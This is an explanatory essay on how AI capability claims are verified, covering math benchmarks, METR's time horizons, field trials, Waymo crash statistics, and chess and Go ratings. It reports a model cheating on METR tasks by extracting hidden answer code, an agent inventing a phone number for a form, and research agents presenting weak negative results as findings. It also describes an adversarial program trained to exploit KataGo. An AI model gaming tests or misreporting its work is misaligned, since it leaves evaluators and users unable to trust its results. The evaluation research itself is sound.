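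Secrecy is the obvious defence, and Epoch AI has published only 12 of the FrontierMath problems. But OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them and can see the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. This does not mean that OpenAI trained its models on the rest, but outsiders cannot rule it out from a single overall score. They would learn more by comparing a model's results on the holdout set with its results on the other problems.

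### Saturation

A benchmark with a perfect answer key can still stop being useful if systems become too good for it. Epoch AI points out that a very good model and an extremely good one both score 100 per cent, just as a bad model and a terrible one both score zero. Testers can tell models apart only while their scores lie between these extremes. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems have passed the top of this range.

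When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its problems. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It later solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, two of which are public, and Epoch AI normally scores models on the other 41. On that basis, 97.6 per cent means 40 correct answers, and each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points.

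The launch score and the September score come from different versions of the test, so part of the rise may be due to the June correction. The correction also changed the highest possible score. If the answer key was wrong for all 19 faulty problems in the original Tier 4, a perfect system would have scored 62 per cent. Scores would have stopped rising at about that level, and an observer who trusted the key could easily have concluded that research mathematics was too hard for the models.

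Astra's result is a strong lower bound on its ability to solve problems like these. Epoch AI could test it further by commissioning a harder tier, but the problem writers would have to find problems whose answers they know and that the models cannot solve.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, uses a measure with no maximum score. METR estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates it.

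METR first pays experienced professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as a task's length, and falls back on experts' estimates or trial runs for tasks without reliable times. A model then attempts each task six times, and software marks most of the results. Finally, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. In simplified notation, the curve is

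$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has an even chance. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80 per cent of three-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 48-hour tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Models usually finish much faster than people. The people in METR's sample were new to each task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new employee than for someone who knows the code well.

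The curve is reliable only if the suite has enough tasks that the model fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as an example. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, but because it had solved some of the hardest tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Of the 228 tasks in the version of the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Fewer still can reach 16 hours, beyond which METR calls its measurements unreliable.

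With so few long tasks, a few marks can change the result substantially. METR (2026) had this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

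METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted those runs as successes, the horizon rose above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The interval for that estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

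Each of these choices requires a different assumption about the tasks on which the model cheated. If METR counts a cheat as a failure, it assumes that the model could not have done the task properly. Cursor's experiment with a different model suggests that this is often false. If METR counts the cheat as a success, it credits the model with work the model did not do. If it drops the run, it assumes that the remaining tasks are a fair guide to the missing ones, although the missing ones were among the longest.

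METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable guess, but a trend is weak evidence about whether a particular model has departed from it.

The human completion times add further uncertainty. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for these failures raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because an error that changes all the horizons by the same factor does not affect their growth rate. ErnestScribbler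 could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones and might affect the growth rate.

METR has since added longer tasks to its suite, which for now raises the highest ability it can measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that draws on *The Information*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling every 3.6 months. However, METR estimated rather than measured how long people would need for the added tasks, so the new results depend on those estimates.

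Some of the new tasks are also more open-ended, which makes them harder to mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. It also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

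These results are credible as long as the researchers know more than the models about what makes an evaluation useful. Once they no longer do, their marks would be unreliable, as the grandmasters' marks were in Manheim's chess example. Longer tasks would not solve this problem.

### Asking questions that nobody has answered

A test that needs an answer key can include only questions that someone has already solved. Some researchers have dropped this requirement. FrontierMath Erdős, for example, consists of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI systems solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget.

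Nobody can write an answer key for an open problem, but a mathematical solution can be checked without one. If the problem is whether every number has some property, a single counterexample settles it, and anyone can check the counterexample by calculation. Without a counterexample, the system has to supply a proof, which mathematicians can read or, if it is in a formal language, a program can check. A "yes" or "no" alone would be little evidence of ability, since a coin toss is right half the time.

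Most subjects lack such clear standards. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 500 unanswered questions in many fields from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Because there are no known answers to compare against, it uses AI models as "validators", which reject a proposed answer if they find errors in it. Human experts can then examine the answers that remain.

The best model's answers passed the validators on 15 per cent of the questions, and people confirmed that some of these answers were correct. Validators can accept wrong answers and reject right ones, so the 15 per cent is not an accuracy score. Researchers can measure these error rates on questions with known answers, but the rates may be different on unsolved questions. A validator may also share the blind spots of the model it is checking, as Goel and colleagues' work on AI judges suggests. People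 make the final decision, but there may be nobody who can reliably judge the hardest answers.

These tests have a big advantage over FrontierMath's ordinary tiers, because they can include questions that their writers cannot solve. There is also no official solution for a model to memorise. A confirmed solution is very good evidence that a system can do something that people had not managed to do, or at least had not made the effort to do.

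It is often hard to know how difficult an unsolved problem is. People may have worked seriously on one for decades and on another for only an afternoon. A problem can also appear unsolved because the paper that solved it is obscure, in which case a system might find the answer instead of working it out. This makes a score of two out of 68 difficult to interpret. Some of the other 66 problems may be solvable with a slightly larger budget, and others may be beyond any existing method.

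Small numbers make it hard to compare systems, too. If a later system solved four of the 68, it might be better than its predecessor or might just have been lucky. Testers cannot easily add more questions, because good open problems are scarce and someone has to confirm that each one is well-posed and still open. Each success also uses up a question, because later models can train on the solution once it is public, and the problem becomes an ordinary test item with a known answer.

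## Driverless cars and trials at work: whether only real-world performance can verify

Even a test of unsolved problems contains only those that somebody thought to include. Some researchers conclude that only real work can show what a system can do. Real work raises problems that nobody foresaw, and some of its results, such as a car crash, can be judged without an expert.

### The argument for real work

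The argument is strongest as a point about sampling. A system's average score across everything it will encounter depends on how often each kind of item occurs. Test designers have to guess these frequencies, and they implicitly assign zero to anything they didn't think of. At work, the system encounters each kind of item as often as it really occurs. If it fails mainly on items that nobody foresaw, adding more test questions of the familiar kinds will never reveal this.

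*Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) gives an example from robotics, taken from work by Raffin and colleagues. On standard benchmarks, a controller that repeated a fixed rhythm and ignored its sensors was competitive with controllers that had learned to walk by trial and error. When the sensors became noisy, or when researchers moved the controllers from simulation to real hardware, the learned controllers got much worse and the simple one kept working. The benchmark scores did not reflect this difference because the benchmarks had no noise.

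Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, add that any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to optimise for. A system's scores can then rise without it getting better at the actual work. *General intelligence test*, a forum post, proposes that testers should not announce the test and should be free to pick any real-world problem. Commenters objected that people also do badly in unfamiliar settings, so perhaps nobody would meet this standard.

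In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", in which AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the share of jobs they can do measures progress. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) describes a version for remote work. A judge gives a program or a skilled professional a computer with internet access and sets several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls. The program passes if it does the job as well as the professional. Andrew Ng argues that developers tune their models to fixed benchmarks, at least indirectly, so he does not let anyone know the job in advance.

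Ng's test still relies on a judge, who chooses the job and decides whether the work is good enough. This is manageable in a call centre, where it is usually clear whether the caller's problem has been solved. It would be much harder if the job were scientific research and the judge could not follow the findings. Testing an AI on real work removes the need to choose test items, but someone must still judge the results unless they are obvious.

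Kapoor and colleagues propose using open-world evaluations, in which researchers closely study a few long, real tasks, to supplement benchmarks rather than replace them. One reason is that benchmarks can also understate a system's abilities, for example when it could do a task but gets stuck on a website's check for robots. In their first evaluation, an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps) had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. It succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention after it forgot where it had stored some login details. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review form. A test of coding alone would not have revealed this or the agent's success with Apple's paperwork.

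### Experienced programmers

METR produced some of the best-known evidence that AI test results can be misleading about performance at work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed and defined 246 tasks they needed to do, and the researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether AI tools were allowed for each one. They compared how long the tasks took. Some earlier field studies had instead counted lines of code, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done.

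The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI. They had expected it to save 24 per cent of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved 20 per cent. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40 per cent. An earlier experiment had found a speed-up of 56 per cent, but on a task more self-contained than most real jobs. Its participants built a very basic web server and could see the automatic tests it had to pass.

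The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models from early 2025. They also knew their projects unusually well, which left less for the AI to add. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up the same people. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 per cent, so it only just excluded no effect.

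METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten original programmers who returned now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR considered the data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided, and one participant finished none of the tasks for which the coin toss ruled out AI.

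METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than its estimates, because the missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from taking part. Field trials can stop working, just as benchmarks can saturate. This one needed people to work without AI for comparison, and fewer would agree to that as the tools became more useful.

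Without a comparison group, researchers have to work from indirect figures. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled Anthropic researchers' effective output, but colleagues at METR disagree. His estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Becker and colleagues designed their trial to avoid this kind of assumption.

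### Novices in a biology laboratory

Some language models outscore experts on benchmarks about laboratory procedures. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models help people with almost no laboratory experience do laboratory work. They gave 153 volunteers access to a laboratory for eight weeks and set tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from assessed the results, mostly with instruments such as an automatic cell counter.

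Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Most people would have expected a clear advantage for AI based on the benchmark scores, and the researchers had planned the trial assuming that AI would raise completion from about 19 to 40 per cent.

But nine successes are too few to show that AI made no difference. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few completions, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, they pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was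 also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of people succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it.

The models caused some of the difficulty, as they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. The volunteers probably contributed too. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to the models, although people who used the models more did no better.

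The trial therefore measured how much mid-2025 models helped novices. A regulator worried about novices needs to know this, and no quiz given to the models would have shown it. The trial did not measure the models' full capability, and a poor laboratory result, like a poor test score, does not set an upper bound on that capability. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case.

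### Agents that tried to do research

When an agent works alone, users can't cause its failures. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. The papers' findings were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments, and had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the results.

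The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the specialists the researchers had surveyed beforehand wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the original researchers' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments and wrote up the negative results as if they were important findings. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats rather than changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6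 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

Agents have beaten human experts at improving small language models when a program could measure the improvement. Choosing what to investigate and noticing that an approach has failed are different skills, and they have no automatic score. There is therefore good evidence that automatically scored benchmarks leave out an important part of research, though that evidence covers only two papers.

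This evidence also depends on human judgement. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Their verdicts are believable because the faults were easy to recognise, such as the claim that no useful signal existed after the agent had tried only a few. An approach better than their own would be harder to judge, and they might reject it for the same reason that Manheim's grandmasters marked down moves better than theirs.

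### How many miles without a death?

Driverless cars largely avoid this problem, because police and hospitals record deaths and injuries whatever anyone thinks of the driving. But deaths are rare, so someone who wants to show that a car is safe has to work out how long a record without deaths needs to be.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 per cent and take logarithms:

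$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a program that reads 300 scans without a mistake may still have an error rate of up to 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were higher, a clean record this long would occur less than one time in twenty.

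According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To match this with a clean record, a driverless car needs

$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars that drove day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years.

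That would show only that the cars were no worse than people. To show that they were somewhat better takes much longer. Suppose they cause 20 per cent fewer deaths. Over a distance in which human drivers would cause B deaths, the cars cause 0.8B on average, with random variation of about √(0.8B). At the usual one-sided 95 per cent level, the gap of 0.2B has to be at least 1.645 times this variation:

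$$0.2B \ge 1.645\sqrt{0.8B} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad B \ge 54$$

Human drivers cause 54 deaths in about five billion miles, and even a test of driverless cars over that distance would miss the difference in death rates about half the time. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, estimated that supporting various claims about deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. It concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

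### Waymo's record

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has driven almost exactly the distance in RAND's best-known calculation. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from the percentages and differences it publishes.

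| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | −82% |

This is strong evidence about injuries. A count of only three serious crashes could be luck, but at 95 per cent confidence the true rate is no more than about 0.029 per million miles. The human rate in Waymo's comparison is 0.21, about seven times as high, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

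The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Waymo's main comparison groups deaths with serious injuries. If none of the three or so serious crashes was fatal, the rule of three puts the highest plausible death rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human average in the RAND calculation. If one was fatal, the rule no longer applies, and the corresponding limit is about 1.75. So a direct count of deaths cannot yet show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

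Fewer serious-injury crashes probably mean fewer deaths, because many of the crashes that injure people badly could also have killed them. This inference assumes that driverless cars have roughly the same mix of crashes as human drivers, but Waymo's mix is different. It had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear collisions, compared with an expected 169. A rare software fault could also cause a type of crash that people never have.

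### The missing comparison

Waymo used police records to estimate that human drivers would have had 1,024 injury crashes, and the estimate depends on several choices. Its human rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so using a national average could make the same driving look much better or worse. Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive and leaves freeways out of the human figures. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

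Police never hear about many human crashes, whereas Waymo must report even minor ones to the federal safety regulator. Waymo therefore assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to about 74 per cent, which would not change the conclusion. Waymo does not correct the figures for serious crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. It acknowledges that no comparison is perfect.

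In a September 2026 post reporting the same figures, Waymo says that "at least 841 people" avoided injury. The company subtracted its crashes from the number expected and assumed that each crash avoided would have injured at least one person. This is a reasonable estimate, but it counts events that did not happen, and its accuracy depends on the human benchmark.

The problem is worse when the system only gives advice, as in Manheim's example of the unlikely drug, because real-world performance can verify only what people let the system do. If people reject the advice, it has no outcome that can be counted the way Waymo's crashes can.

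### Failure rates too low to test

Road deaths are common compared with the failures that aircraft engineers worry about. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined software whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft control software. Such software is typically required to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy. Even ten thousand copies running day and night would take 34 years.

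Butler and Finelli also considered two ways to shorten the test. One was to track how failures became rarer as programmers fixed faults, and to extend the trend. They found that this still required far too much testing. The other was to have separate teams write several versions of the program, so that the correct versions could outvote one that failed. If two versions each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But different programmers often make mistakes in the same difficult places. To confirm that the versions fail independently at such low rates, engineers would need about as much testing as they had hoped to avoid.

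Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, says that safety-critical AI should fail at most about once in 100 million hours, and that current AI components cannot achieve this. Waymo's cars have driven for about 14 million hours, assuming an average speed of 20 miles an hour. Even with no failures, that record could only show that the failure rate is below about 22 in 100 million hours.

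Human drivers would not meet this standard either. At the same speed, the death rate used by RAND is about 22 deaths per 100 million hours. A large fleet can therefore test in a few years whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers, at least if they are much safer, but not whether they are as reliable as aircraft. Engineers support claims of that reliability for conventional systems partly by analysing their design, but Joseph Sifakis argues that AI systems are too opaque for that.

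### When the system changes

These calculations all assume that the system stays the same while evidence accumulates, but developers want to change it, especially after a failure. In July 2026, Waymo was adapting the sixth generation of its driving system to a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. Waymo's record combines all the miles it has driven without a human driver, but passengers want to know how safe the car they are about to ride in is.

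Suppose only a tenth of the 271 million miles came from the current version. If that version had caused no deaths, its record would show only that its death rate was below about 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the human average. To use the older miles as well, someone has to argue that the update did not make the system more dangerous. That is usually a sensible assumption for a small change, but the support for it comes from knowledge of the software and tests of the change, not from the miles themselves.

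Language models change faster. Two of the companies in Hong and colleagues' trial released new models during its eight weeks, and participants started to use them. The results appeared six months after the trial ended. This delay is a disadvantage compared with a benchmark, which testers can run on a new model within days. They can also rerun the benchmark on an old model and compare the two. That comparison is less reliable for tasks on the open internet, which Kapoor and colleagues point out may be easier a year later because more information is available.

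### Between the test and the road

Some abilities also have to be known before release. If a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, a developer could not responsibly release it and wait to see whether anyone did. The same difficulty is central to Kalra and Paddock's argument about driverless cars. The cars need to drive hundreds of millions of miles on public roads to prove that they are safe, and other people will be sharing those roads before their safety is known.

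The usual answer is to combine different kinds of evidence and increase exposure gradually. Waymo first drives a new vehicle or enters a new city with a specialist on board, then carries only employees without the specialist, and later opens the service to the public. In Houston, it opened to people on a waiting list in February 2026 and to everyone in August. A fault that appears early should harm fewer people than it would in a full service.

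The early stages provide very little statistical evidence about deaths. After a million miles without one, the rule of three gives a limit of 300 per 100 million miles, about 275 times the human average. When Waymo (2023) published the results of its first million driverless miles, it presented them together with reconstructions of fatal crashes and tests of how well the system avoided collisions. These tests are useful because they concentrate on the dangerous moments. The rate of serious failures per mile can be written as

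$$r = \sum_{s} f(s)\, q(s)$$

where f(s) is how often a situation s occurs per mile and q(s) is the probability that the system fails in it. If a child runs out from behind a parked van once in a million miles, a car would need about a billion miles to meet a thousand such cases. On a test track or in a simulator, engineers can stage a thousand of them and estimate q(s) directly. They can take f(s) from ordinary traffic records.

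This works only for situations on the engineers' list, so it has the same weakness as fixed tests. Real crashes are a better source for the list than imagination, but most of them involved human drivers. A situation that only a computer handles badly may be missing from the list until a driverless car encounters it. Finding such cases still requires road miles, even though there are too few miles to measure every risk.

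Controlled trials fill a similar gap for language models. They use real people and real equipment, and a comparison group shows what would have happened without the AI. Researchers can also replace the dangerous part of a task with something safe. Hong and colleagues had volunteers make a virus used in gene therapy, which is not known to cause disease. That made the experiment acceptable, but it didn't show how much harder a dangerous virus would be to make. The volunteers also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as someone working in secret would.

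Gradual release is less helpful for AI models that could help people build weapons than it is for cars. A faulty driverless taxi can hurt a few people before the company takes it off the road. With such a model, the first serious misuse could be the disaster the developer was trying to prevent, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Developers therefore have to decide whether to release the model based on tests and trials, before they have evidence from real-world use.

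## Chess and Go programs: ability shown by winning

Board-game programs avoid most of these difficulties. They can lose a million games before release without hurting anyone, and the rules determine who won. Chess and Go are therefore the clearest cases in which people have verified an ability greater than their own.

In 1968, the chess master David Levy bet two AI researchers $1,000 that no computer would beat him within ten years. According to *Chess and Informatics*, a timeline of computer chess, he won the bet in 1978 by beating a program called Chess 4.7, with a score of 4.5 to 1.5. The program won one game, the first that any computer had won against a master. In 1997, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. Anyone could tell who had won these matches from the score, without needing grandmasters to grade the moves as they do in Manheim's example.

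### Ratings above the human range

Chess federations combine results like these into ratings, using a system devised by Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score for A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player with a lead of 400 points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10⁻¹), or about 91 per cent. Deep Blue's 58 per cent against Kasparov corresponds to a lead of about 58 points, although six games are too few to show that it was the stronger player at all.

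A chain of matches can measure strength far above any person's. Suppose program P scores 91 per cent against the world champion, Q scores 91 per cent against P, and R scores 91 per cent against Q. R is then 1,200 Elo points above the champion and should score 99.9 per cent against him. The champion would probably lose all of a hundred games against R, and the result would look the same if R were 2,000 points ahead, but the matches between programs would distinguish the two cases. The estimate of R's lead is uncertain by about 200 points either way with 100 games in each match, and by about 20 with 10,000.

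Manheim says that a grandmaster who plays a program can't necessarily tell whether it is a bit better or far better. Games between programs showed that the programs did not pull far ahead of the best humans until about a decade after Deep Blue.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues used a chain of comparisons to estimate how much stronger KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is than the best human. Another program, ELF OpenGo, had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Strictly, that record supports only a win rate of at least 83 per cent. The researchers assumed that ELF OpenGo would win at least 90 per cent of games against the best human, which put it about 400 rating points ahead. They then used matches between programs to compare ELF OpenGo with KataGo. This placed KataGo more than 600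 points above the top-ranked player, who should therefore score about 2 per cent against it.

A handicap gives a more direct comparison, because a large enough head start makes the contest even. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he lost the first game and won the next two. Other professionals had lost unofficial games with the same head start, and some had lost with four stones, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea’s top Go player Shin Jin-seo becomes first pro to beat KataGo*.

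Shin's gap to KataGo may therefore be about two stones, though three games are weak evidence, and he said he wasn't confident of winning consistently with that handicap. In International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, he called beating AI in an even game "currently impossible".

### Predicting the result without the moves

People can be sure of a skill they can't follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, discusses this in his essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He can't predict Kasparov's chess moves. If he tried, he would guess the best move he could find, and he would make the same guess for an ordinary grandmaster in the same position. He concludes that his belief in Kasparov's greater skill is a prediction about how the game will end.

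He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive, even though he can't predict any of the turns. To do so, he has to know where his friend is trying to go and that his friend can find the way. An observer who doesn't know what counts as winning can't make such a prediction or check it afterwards.

Chess and Go have fixed rules that define winning and cover everything that can happen on the board, and both sides accept the result. Programs can easily play thousands of games from the same starting position. A program can also play a copy of itself, so it always has an equally strong opponent, however strong it becomes. This keeps the test from saturating as FrontierMath did.

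Most work lacks at least one of these features. Two doctors can't treat the same patient from the same starting point to see who does better, and patients may disagree about whether a longer life with severe side effects counts as a success. Programmers can easily repeat a task, but the SWE-bench audits showed how hard it is to write a fair rule for success. Deaths and injuries are a clear measure of driverless cars' safety, but collecting enough data takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. There is no agreed way to score a scientist's choice of research question, and nobody can rerun the following decade with a different choice.

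### A program that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

KataGo had a serious weakness that its results had not revealed, even though Go games have a clear winner. Wang and colleagues found the weakness by training another program to beat one fixed version of KataGo.

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. It examines possible continuations before choosing a move, and it plays better when it examines more positions.

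The attacker began with random play and improved over about a million games. It learned only from its own moves, because it was meant to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It could run KataGo's network to predict the replies to a move, but had no access to the network's weights. The researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to a stronger version whenever it won often enough.

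The researchers' first successful attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both sides pass. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go, and it won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. This could be dismissed as a technicality, so the researchers tested the attacker again on a modified KataGo. The modified version could not pass until passing no longer affected the result, and the attacker lost every game against it.

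The researchers trained a new attacker against the changed program, using about 14 per cent of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, and it found a flaw in KataGo's play. The attacker sets up a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could often save the ring, but its network typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent until it is too late, sometimes until one move before the capture.

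The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it plays far better than the best humans. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 36 of 50 games at ten million positions per move, a search that takes over an hour even on a powerful home computer.

The attacker scores 97.3 per cent against KataGo, yet it plays Go badly and amateurs beat it. Under Elo's formula, that score would put the attacker more than 600 points above KataGo and more than 1,200 above the best human, who would be expected to beat it less than once in 1,500 games. The formula is wrong here because it gives every player a single number, which can't represent a circle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. Wang and colleagues' own rating of KataGo assumes that there are no such circles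 among the players in their chain.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games, then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a popular Go server, a version of KataGo that the team had not set up. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones. Shin, a far better player, needed two extra stones when he played KataGo without this method.

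### Average and worst case

After these results, a forum post appeared under the title *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Whether that is true depends on which opponents count. If w(o) is a program's expected score against opponent o, and p(o) is how often it meets that opponent, then

$$\text{average} = \sum_o p(o)\,w(o), \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_o w(o)$$

Matches against professionals and other programs had shown that KataGo's average win rate was superhuman. The attack does not change that, because the average would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point if one opponent in a thousand used the ring method. However, KataGo's worst-case win rate was at most about 3 per cent when it was set to search 4,096 positions per move, which is not superhuman because amateurs can beat the opponent that held it to that score.

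*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) describes a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock. This player does as well as anyone can against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every time to one who always chooses paper. A tester who used only random opponents would see no difference in results between this player and one who also chose at random, whom nobody can beat in the long run.

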